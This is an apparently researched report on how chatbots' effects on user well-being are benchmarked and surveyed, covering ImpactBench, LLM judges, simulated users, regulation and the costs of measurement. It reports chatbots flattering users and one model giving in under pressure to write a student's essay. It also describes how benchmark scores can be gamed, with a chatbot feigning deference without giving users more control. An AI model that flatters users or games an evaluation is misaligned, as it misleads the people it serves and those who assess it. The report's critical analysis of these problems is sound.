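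Terra had the best overall scores on both kinds of metric, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family that also served as the judge. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, so someone should repeat the scoring with a judge from another company. The team had Luna judge 240 conversations three times each, and it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5 percent of them, but this test would not detect a consistent bias.

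### How often experts agreed with the judge

A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3 percent of cases. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

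The reported kappa of 0.667 implies a chance agreement of 50 percent, since the observed agreement was 83.3 percent and (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. The judge's agreement was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

The sample was small. Only 36 of the 162 conversations had more than one reviewer, and a majority means little when there is only one reviewer. If the 83.3 percent refers to those 36, it represents 30 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 92 percent. Those conversations also came from an earlier set of models.

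The experts often disagreed with each other too. On the four metrics with several reviewers, pairs of experts gave the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) between 44 and 73 percent of the time. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had supported a learner's own reasoning, and the models also scored worst on learning. Some experts questioned whether feeling close to an AI system is always harmful. In 20 of 33 assessments, the experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric.

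### Two other benchmarks

The 2025 Flourishing AI Benchmark covers seven areas of life, including relationships, finances and faith. It uses single questions, so it can't measure whether a chatbot gives in to repeated requests. HumaneBench tests 15 models on 800 scenarios based on eight principles, according to the technology site Built In. It also tests whether models still follow those principles when instructed to ignore them.

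ImpactBench adapted metrics from the Flourishing AI Benchmark and HumaneBench and tested them in its own simulated conversations. The same ten models showed 80.1 percent of the desirable behaviours from the Flourishing AI Benchmark but 64.4 percent of those from HumaneBench. A model's score therefore depends a good deal on which benchmark defines good behaviour.

### From simulated conversations to real people

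ImpactBench's simulated users were trying to cause failures, so its failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Ten reviewers from the project found 81 percent of sampled conversations at least somewhat realistic, but said 71 percent put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot.

Simulated users can look realistic without matching real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing simulated and real users on eight dimensions, including what they want, how they react to answers and how much they already know. In early tests of a suicide-risk benchmark, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians found the simulated users highly realistic but rated the chatbots' safety inconsistently.

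The tested model may also behave differently in the product people use. ImpactBench tests models through the API, the connection that software developers use, whereas most people use an app or website that adds its own hidden instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using identical prompts on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores averaged 3.4 points lower in the chatbots, and the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the chatbot. Companies don't reveal exactly which model each product runs, so slightly different models may explain some of the gap. Even so, a sycophancy benchmark that uses only the API could badly underestimate how much flattery users get.

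The hardest part is showing how a chatbot's behaviour affects someone's life. No published study seems to have compared scores on any of these three benchmarks with measured outcomes for users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls this comparison an essential next step and warns that the scores don't directly measure effects on users.

For one chatbot behaviour, sycophancy, there is some experimental evidence of an effect on users. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial by Lujain Ibrahim and others that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person social life and were more likely to return to the chatbot. This is good evidence that tests should penalize sycophancy, but it doesn't validate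 hundreds of other metrics. Experts' expectations can also be wrong. For example, a trial found that hiding toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed, although it had seemed an obvious improvement.

Comparing the ten models' scores with their users' well-being would be a weak test. With only ten models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Detecting a 0.1 SD difference in well-being between two models would take about 1,600 users of each. Funders would probably learn more from trials like Ibrahim's, which change one behaviour in one chatbot and then survey its users. The first trials could test the behaviours that count most towards the scores.

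### Whether public scores start a race to improve

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that spent years campaigning about the harms of social media, argues that good public scores would change companies' behaviour. Developers want to be known for the best model, so they watch the capability rankings and invest in climbing them. The Center thinks they might compete in the same way over whose model best supports critical thinking or handles a mental health crisis.

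AI companies care about benchmarks. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported that companies bragged about their scores even though experts considered many of the tests close to meaningless. Models have also improved so quickly that researchers keep having to write harder exams. But this is weak evidence that the scores caused companies to race, because customers pay for better coding and reasoning whether or not anyone publishes a ranking.

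A company can lose customers by making its chatbot behave better. In one ImpactBench conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas and then, under pressure, wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in." A chatbot that refused would score better but might lose the student as a user. Users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the flattering chatbot. Schools and parents may want something different, so companies seem more likely to compete on benchmark scores where schools or parents choose the product.

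ImpactBench publishes its results as an "AI Nutrition Label", and food labels are a useful comparison. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Siyi Shangguan found that labelling was associated with 64 percent less trans fat and 9 percent less sodium in products, but no clear change in saturated fat. Manufacturers can evidently respond strongly to a label when they have a substitute that customers accept. Scientists had also established that trans fat was harmful before regulators put it on labels, whereas nobody has established that most of the behaviours on the AI label are harmful.

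### Training to the test

A public ranking also encourages companies to improve the score without improving the product. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would, by chance, be about 2 standard deviations of measurement noise above the average. Publishing only that score would make the model look better than it was.

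Anyone can inspect ImpactBench's metrics and conversations, and MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* explains how to run the tests. This openness lets critics find bad metrics, but it also lets developers train models to score well on the tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers use failures on autonomy, learning and dependence in training. A chatbot could then learn to ask "What matters most to you?" before making the decision anyway, which might raise its score without giving the user any more control. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations showed a milder version of this problem, with larger gains on the company's own automated test than in clinicians' ratings.

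The organizers could keep some situations secret and occasionally change the judge, which would make it harder to memorize answers or exploit one judge's habits. These steps wouldn't fix a metric that never tracked users' well-being.

ImpactBench is new, and it is too early to know whether developers will compete to score well on it. The MIT Media Lab encourages companies to use it before releasing a model. The endorsements on the benchmark's website come from a politician, an investor and the heads of several organizations, but none come from a developer whose model it tested.

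### Outside access to conversations

Real conversations could at least show how often the behaviours in a benchmark occur. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations. Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about each one. The researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations and never saw the conversations themselves.

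The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. ImpactBench's simulated users, by contrast, keep pressing the chatbot to take over. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. The warmth may have lifted their mood, or Claude may have been warmer towards cheerful people.

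Anthropic had no say over the findings, though it reviewed the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude. It also chose research groups it already knew. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because they strongly suspected that bad wording had made Claude's categories misleading. Outside researchers can't easily catch such errors without reading the conversations. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it hasn't decided how far it can expand the work.

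This kind of access can't connect a conversation to what happened afterwards, because the pilot didn't follow individual users. Researchers could get around this by recruiting people who agree to export their chat histories and answer regular surveys. Volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but the researchers wouldn't need a company's permission.

### Legal duties to assess well-being

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to consider well-being. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", the company behind it must assess certain risks every year, including serious harm to a person's "physical and mental well-being". The company must then reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide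 turnover.

The Act has already changed one product, TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. After TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024, the Commission opened a case, partly because TikTok hadn't first assessed whether the rewards might be addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission didn't have to show that the rewards had lowered anyone's well-being. This suggests that a duty to assess risks, backed by fines, can change a company's behavior faster than a published score can.

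The duty gives companies a reason to use well-being measures, but the Act doesn't specify which ones. A company writes its own assessment and can pick measures that make its product look safe. An independent, validated instrument would make this harder if auditors or the Commission insisted on it. For chatbots, the duty applies only to services that the Commission designates. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation.

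The Act also lets approved researchers demand internal data from very large platforms to study these risks. Unlike Anthropic's pilot, this right doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But Wang and colleagues cite audits suggesting that platforms may provide data that doesn't match what users see.

California took a narrower approach with Senate Bill 243, which its governor signed in October 2025. The MIT Media Lab says people cited its earlier research on AI companions as a key inspiration for the bill. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those referrals are easy to count, but a rise could mean either that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become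 better at detecting distress.

### Who pays for the benchmarks

Technology companies and foundations pay for much of this work, and the sums they have published are fairly small. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports ImpactBench. The Omidyar Network supported the 2025 workshop where ImpactBench began, which MIT Media Lab says brought together 80 experts from over 40 institutions. Neither amount is public. The lab says its own grants for projects on AI and human flourishing are $5,000 to $10,000 each. Governments pay for some studies of users, including Luettgau's trial of AI advice, which came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

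In 2025, Humanity AI, a group of foundations whose director has endorsed ImpactBench, pledged a much larger sum, $500 million over five years. That money also has to cover education, work, democracy and other subjects, so the share for measurement may be small.

AI developers have offered more money than the lab's small grants. In December 2025, OpenAI announced up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. In 2026, Anthropic opened a $5 million programme for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' well-being. Grantees work independently and publish their tests for any developer to use. A company that chooses who gets money to evaluate products like its own has an obvious conflict of interest. Google has one too, because it supported ImpactBench, which tests two of its models. Those models came sixth and eighth on desirable behaviour, so there is no sign that Google's support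 led to good scores.

Anthropic's summary of what it wants from applicants includes clear definitions, help from clinicians, realistic conversations and automated graders that researchers have checked against experts. In the summary, Anthropic doesn't ask applicants to show that models with better scores leave their users better off.

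## What a measurement costs and how AI changes the price

Someone has to survey a chatbot's users to find out whether a better benchmark score leaves them better off. One answer can cost from about a cent to hundreds of dollars, depending on who asks and how. AI has made it much cheaper to ask people questions and sort their replies. It has helped researchers less with finding a representative sample, and it hasn't shortened the months they must wait to see how those people are doing later.

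### The price of an answer

Interviews in people's homes are probably the most expensive survey method, because interviewers have to travel and often visit several times. Survey agencies rarely record what each visit costs, so there is no standard price, but a careful interview in a rich country typically costs hundreds of dollars. Telephone interviews avoid the travel. In an Australian community survey published in 2012, each completed telephone interview cost about A$54, roughly twice as much as a postal questionnaire.

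Web panels, whose members have already agreed to take surveys, are cheaper. The Cooperative Election Study, an American academic survey, sells research teams a share of its questionnaire. Tisch College's *Building Robust & Inclusive Democracy* gives the 2025 price as $14,000 for 1,000 people, plus $11 for each extra person. A team gets ten minutes for its own questions, plus the answers to ten minutes of questions shared by all teams.

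A company pays almost nothing to put a question in its own app, but doing so uses up some of its users' patience. At Kuaishou, users click on fewer than 2 percent of survey questions, so each answer takes more than 50 interruptions on average.

The price of an AI-led interview depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Suppose that on each of 20 turns, the model rereads an average of 3,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes 200. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the interview costs $0.18 for reading and $0.06 for writing, or $0.24 in total. A single prediction or judgment costs even less. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human answer and $0.01 for a language model's prediction of that answer.

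| Method | Cost per response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Household interview | Probably hundreds of dollars | Rough figure for rich countries |
| Telephone interview | About $54 | Australian survey, 2012 |
| Web panel | $11 to $14 | Cooperative Election Study, 2025 |
| In-app question | Almost no money | More than 50 interruptions at Kuaishou |
| AI-led interview | About $0.24 | Invented example above, with unpaid volunteers |
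| LLM judge | About $0.01 | Illustrative price for one prediction |

These prices cover different things. The web panel's price includes finding the people, while the prices in the last three rows are for someone who already has users or conversations to study.

Human interviewers now find it harder to get responses. The response rate of Britain's Labour Force Survey fell by more than two-thirds in a decade. The response rate of the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, so the number of people Pew had to sample for each completed interview rose from about 3 to about 17. Interviewers' wages make up most of the cost of a call, and interviewers earn the same when nobody answers.

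Web panels haven't obviously become cheaper either. The Cooperative Election Study charged $13,000 for a team's module in 2022, a price that depended on expected support from the National Science Foundation. By 2025 the price had risen to $14,000, roughly in line with inflation, but the study used a single questionnaire that year instead of surveying people before and after an election, as it had in 2022.

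### 80,508 interviews in one week

The largest change is in open-ended interviews, which used to need a trained person for every conversation. Anthropic first tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. If a human interviewer could do five of these interviews a day, finishing them in a five-day week would have taken about 3,200 interviewers, not counting the time needed to translate and read the transcripts.

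The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked set questions and then chose its own follow-ups, which produced answers that a checkbox survey would have missed. Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about spending time with their families. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, so a small research team could analyse the whole set.

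At the invented price above, the interviews would have cost Anthropic about $19,000. The same number of responses from a web panel at $11 each would cost about $890,000.

However, the two samples wouldn't be equally good. Anthropic points out that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns. About 23,000 of them lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Overall, 67 percent viewed AI positively. The usual margin of error on that figure is about 0.3 percentage points, but it accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and this sample wasn't random.

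Suppose the people who accepted the invitation were 5 points more positive than the users Anthropic wanted to learn about. A random sample of 100 users would typically miss the true figure by about the same amount, so the 80,508 interviews would be about as accurate as that sample on this question. The interviews would still be far better for discovering what people worry about, because a concern that affects one user in a thousand would probably come up dozens of times.

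### What it costs to detect a small effect

A company or funder usually wants to compare two groups, such as people with the old and new versions of a chatbot. The number of people needed in each group is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² = 15.7 / effect²

with the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

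The table uses two prices for this. The web panel charges $11 for an extra person, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent $107 on recruitment for each person who answered its last survey.

| Effect | People per group | Cost of both groups at $11 each | Cost of both groups at $107 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | $35,000 | $336,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | $138,000 | $1.3 million |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | $384,000 | $3.7 million |
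| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | $3.5 million | $33.6 million |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, so it costs four times as much. Most of the ranking changes that platforms have tested moved well-being by less than 0.05 SD. At $107 per person, a single comparison precise enough to detect a change that small could easily cost more than a million dollars. The challenge's original estimate of $50,000 per algorithm was far too low for that.

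A large foundation could afford these experiments at the lower price, but that price covers only one survey of people already in a panel, not persuading them to install something, use it for months and come back at the end.

### Combining predictions with real answers

A company could try to save money by surveying fewer people and predicting everyone else's answers. Predictions alone are risky, because a model that is a little too optimistic will be wrong about everyone in the same direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to use the predictions and remove this bias:

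estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) for the people surveyed

A company might survey 1,000 users and find that their average life satisfaction is 7.0. A model that uses their activity logs had predicted 7.3, which is 0.3 too high. The model predicts an average of 7.4 for all ten million users, so the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.3, or 7.1. This is higher than the survey average because the survey happened to reach slightly less satisfied users, which we can tell from their lower predicted average.

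The method makes no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. But the original version can make an estimate less precise if the predictions are poor. Suppose predictions vary as much from person to person as real answers do, but correlate with them at only 0.2. The corrected estimate would then need 60 percent more human answers than a plain survey to reach the same precision. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixed this by multiplying the predictions by a weight that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative.

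If predictions are free, unlimited and optimally weighted, the number of human answers needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. For an effect of 0.05 SD, with predictions for everyone in both groups, the savings would be as follows:

| Correlation | Fewer human answers | People surveyed per group | Cost of both groups at $11 each |
|---|---|---|---|
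| No predictions | – | 6,280 | $138,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 6,030 | $133,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4,710 | $104,000 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2,260 | $50,000 |

One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers had a correlation of 0.2, which is good enough to improve a feed but saves almost nothing on a survey. A person's own earlier answer is often a better predictor. In Krueger and Schkade's retest, life-satisfaction answers given two weeks apart correlated at 0.59, so surveying everyone once before an experiment could cut the number of people needed by about 35 percent. This requires an extra survey, but asking an existing participant another question costs much less than recruiting a new one.

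Noise in human answers also limits how well any model can predict them. If only 59 percent of the variation in a single answer reflects something stable about the person, even a model that predicted that stable part perfectly would correlate with the answer at only √0.59, or about 0.77, and the saving could not exceed 59 percent. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, gives this noise as a reason to expect modest gains, however many simulated answers researchers add.

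### Conditions for using the method

The people surveyed and the people whose answers the model predicts have to represent the same population, at least after weighting. The model must not have been trained on the answers used to correct it, or its errors will look smaller than they are. The survey also has to be large enough to estimate the model's bias accurately, which is a problem for small groups.

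Nonresponse is the most serious difficulty in measuring well-being. If miserable users ignore the survey, both the average answer and the correction will come mostly from happier people, and the method's estimate would be precise but too high. Wei and Zhu (2026) state in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the method doesn't fix nonresponse.

They also provide the best evidence on how large the savings are. They took 83 questions from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health, and combined the answers with more than 3 million census records per survey. Ordinary statistical models, trained on earlier answers, made the surveys as precise as ones with 7 to 12 percent more people. Language models added less than 3 percent.

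The gains varied widely by subject. For people's ratings of their own health, the gain was equivalent to surveying about a third more people. For mental health it was typically 4 to 6 percent, and for opinions and well-being it was mostly 8 percent or less. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes 12,560 people, and an 8 percent gain would reduce that by about 930, saving about $10,000 at the web panel's price. Gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages, which is discouraging for anyone testing a product.

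Other studies have found similar limits. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating people's answers as the standard and a language model's as extra information. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that when they added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones, the combined data was worth at most 11,275 real decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested the approach with 100 human answers and found a gain of at most 14 percent.

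van Loon and Kanopka's software guide has a much more optimistic example. With a budget of $5,000, it recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 more, and the result is as precise as a survey of about 1,900 people. But the predictions in the example are invented, and they correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77, far better than language models usually manage. Even then, 97 percent of the money goes to people.

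Language models have an advantage when a question is new. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's self-rated health correlated with the real answers at 0.44, nearly as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. A funder testing a new questionnaire could use such predictions before collecting much data. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers the next step, deciding in advance how many human answers to collect for each question.

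### Simulated people

Some researchers want to go further and replace human respondents with language models. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues for this on statistical grounds. An experiment on 100 people, in its simplest design, has only about a 52 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. With 1,000 simulated answers, which cost almost nothing, the chance is over 99.9 percent.

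That calculation is right about the model's answers, but simulating more of them only makes the estimate of those answers more precise. If the model predicts that a candid chatbot makes people miserable, but real people like it, a million simulated users will produce a very precise estimate that is wrong.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate each participant in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The participants had either received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change or been in a control group. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to a standard regression's error of 23 to 24. But their estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regression's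 error of 4.3 to 4.4.

Choosing prompts by how realistic the answers looked often made the estimated effects less accurate. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers produced the most realistic responses but increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error on environmental actions rose from 8 points to 44. The models also overstated how well beliefs predict behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation.

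A simulated test of a chatbot could fail in the same way, by predicting that someone who says they feel supported will also see more of their friends. The models in Li and Ji's study were small and are now old, and the regression was trained on real answers, so current models may do better, but finding out would take a real experiment. The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. Cummins (2025) compared 252 reasonable configurations and found that they varied substantially in how well they matched human data.

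### Estimating well-being from a written description

A related idea is to ask a language model to estimate how satisfied someone is from a description of them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 64,000 people in 64 countries, using facts from the World Values Survey such as income, health and how free people felt. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average error was 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a regression.

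| Group | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|
| People who rated their lives 4 or below | Largest errors |
| People who rated their lives 6 to 8 | Smallest errors |
| People who rated their lives 10 | Errors rose again |
| People in poorer countries with less internet use | Larger errors for most models |

Both the regression and the language models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, and the language models were especially inaccurate. A company that used such estimates to find struggling users would be applying them to the people for whom they are least accurate.

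The models also underestimated differences between countries. After accounting for people's circumstances, actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, but the models' estimates were mostly within half a point of zero. They gave too much weight to education and too little to income and personal freedom. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people write about happiness, which is a poor guide in countries that produce little of the training text.

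Telling one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa improved its estimates for that region but left a considerable gap. It also changed the model's estimates for some other countries, although the added fact wasn't about them. The models tested are also out of date and weren't trained for the task. Real conversations might reveal more than a list of facts, but estimates based on them would still need to be checked group by group, because a low average error can hide large errors for unhappy people.

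### Costs that AI lowers and costs that remain

AI is most useful for sorting text. Hullman expects larger gains there than in simulating people, because human coders who follow clear rules agree with each other more than survey respondents agree with their own earlier answers. A model can process thousands of interviews in an afternoon. It can also translate both questions and replies.

Cheap AI coding still needs some human checking. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation by Naoki Egami and others in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. Using those labels directly in a regression produced a bias of about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The problem arises when errors are more common in one group than another. For example, if an LLM judge is slightly worse at spotting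 flattery in conversations with teenagers, a comparison between teenagers and adults will be wrong even if the judge is very accurate overall. The correction used in prediction-powered inference works here too, provided people label a random sample of the conversations.

A model can also translate a questionnaire into 70 languages within seconds, but researchers still have to test each translation on speakers of that language.

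AI has barely changed the cost of recruitment. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent most of its recruitment budget on finding people, and free AI interviewers would have saved almost none of that money. However, AI coding tools might have made its browser extension cheaper to build.

AI may make recruitment more expensive. Wei and Zhu cite warnings that AI-generated answers threaten the integrity of surveys. If chatbots can fill in paid questionnaires for people, panel companies have to spend more on checking that their members are human, and researchers have more reason to pay for in-person interviews.

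AI can't shorten the time needed to observe long-term effects. In a year-long study of how a chatbot affects friendships, the original model will probably be replaced before the study ends, though the results could still show whether a behavior that persists across models, such as flattery, is harmful.

### Whether philanthropy is needed

One objection to funding better measurement is that measurement will get cheap without grants. This seems largely right for asking, translating and coding. AI companies have the users, the models and a reason to understand their customers, and Anthropic ran 80,508 interviews without a grant. Economists have released open-source software for AI-led interviews, and van Loon and Kanopka's statistical package is public. A foundation that paid for a cheaper way to ask questions today might find that everyone had one within a year or two.

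Companies have a much weaker incentive to pay for validation, which means checking cheap scores against what happens to people. Every company would benefit from knowing which chatbot behaviours predict loneliness six months later, but the company that paid to find out would be helping its competitors and might embarrass itself. Companies also have little commercial reason to study people who have quit their products or who live in countries that bring in little revenue, even though these are some of the people a cheap measure is most likely to get wrong.

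Validating a measure can also cost less than testing a product. Suppose a funder recruited 5,000 people who agreed to share their chatbot conversations and answer well-being questions for six months. At $107 each, recruitment would cost $535,000. If the funder split them into two groups, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. But it could estimate the correlation between any conversation score and later well-being to within about 0.03, which is enough to rule out scores that predict almost nothing. Researchers could test hundreds of scores on the same people, as long as they confirmed the best ones on new data. They could then use the correlations to choose which behaviours to test in an expensive experiment, though the correlations alone wouldn't prove that a behaviour caused harm.

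The panel would need extra people from the groups where predictions fail. If 5 percent of its members had low life satisfaction, it would include only 250 such people, and a correlation among them would have a margin of error of about 0.12. A funder should probably recruit several times that many and pay for home or telephone interviews with people who never join web panels.

Developers could train on any answers that became public, as they can with an open benchmark, so the organizers could publish older rounds, keep the newest private, and run companies' scoring models on it themselves. That would also protect the conversations, which may be too personal to publish in any form.

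The Cooperative Election Study splits its cost among research teams. Each team buys its own questions, keeps those answers private for a time, and also receives the answers to a common set of questions. AI companies and academics could share a well-being panel in the same way, and a foundation could pay for the random sample, the long follow-up and the questions that nobody would buy.
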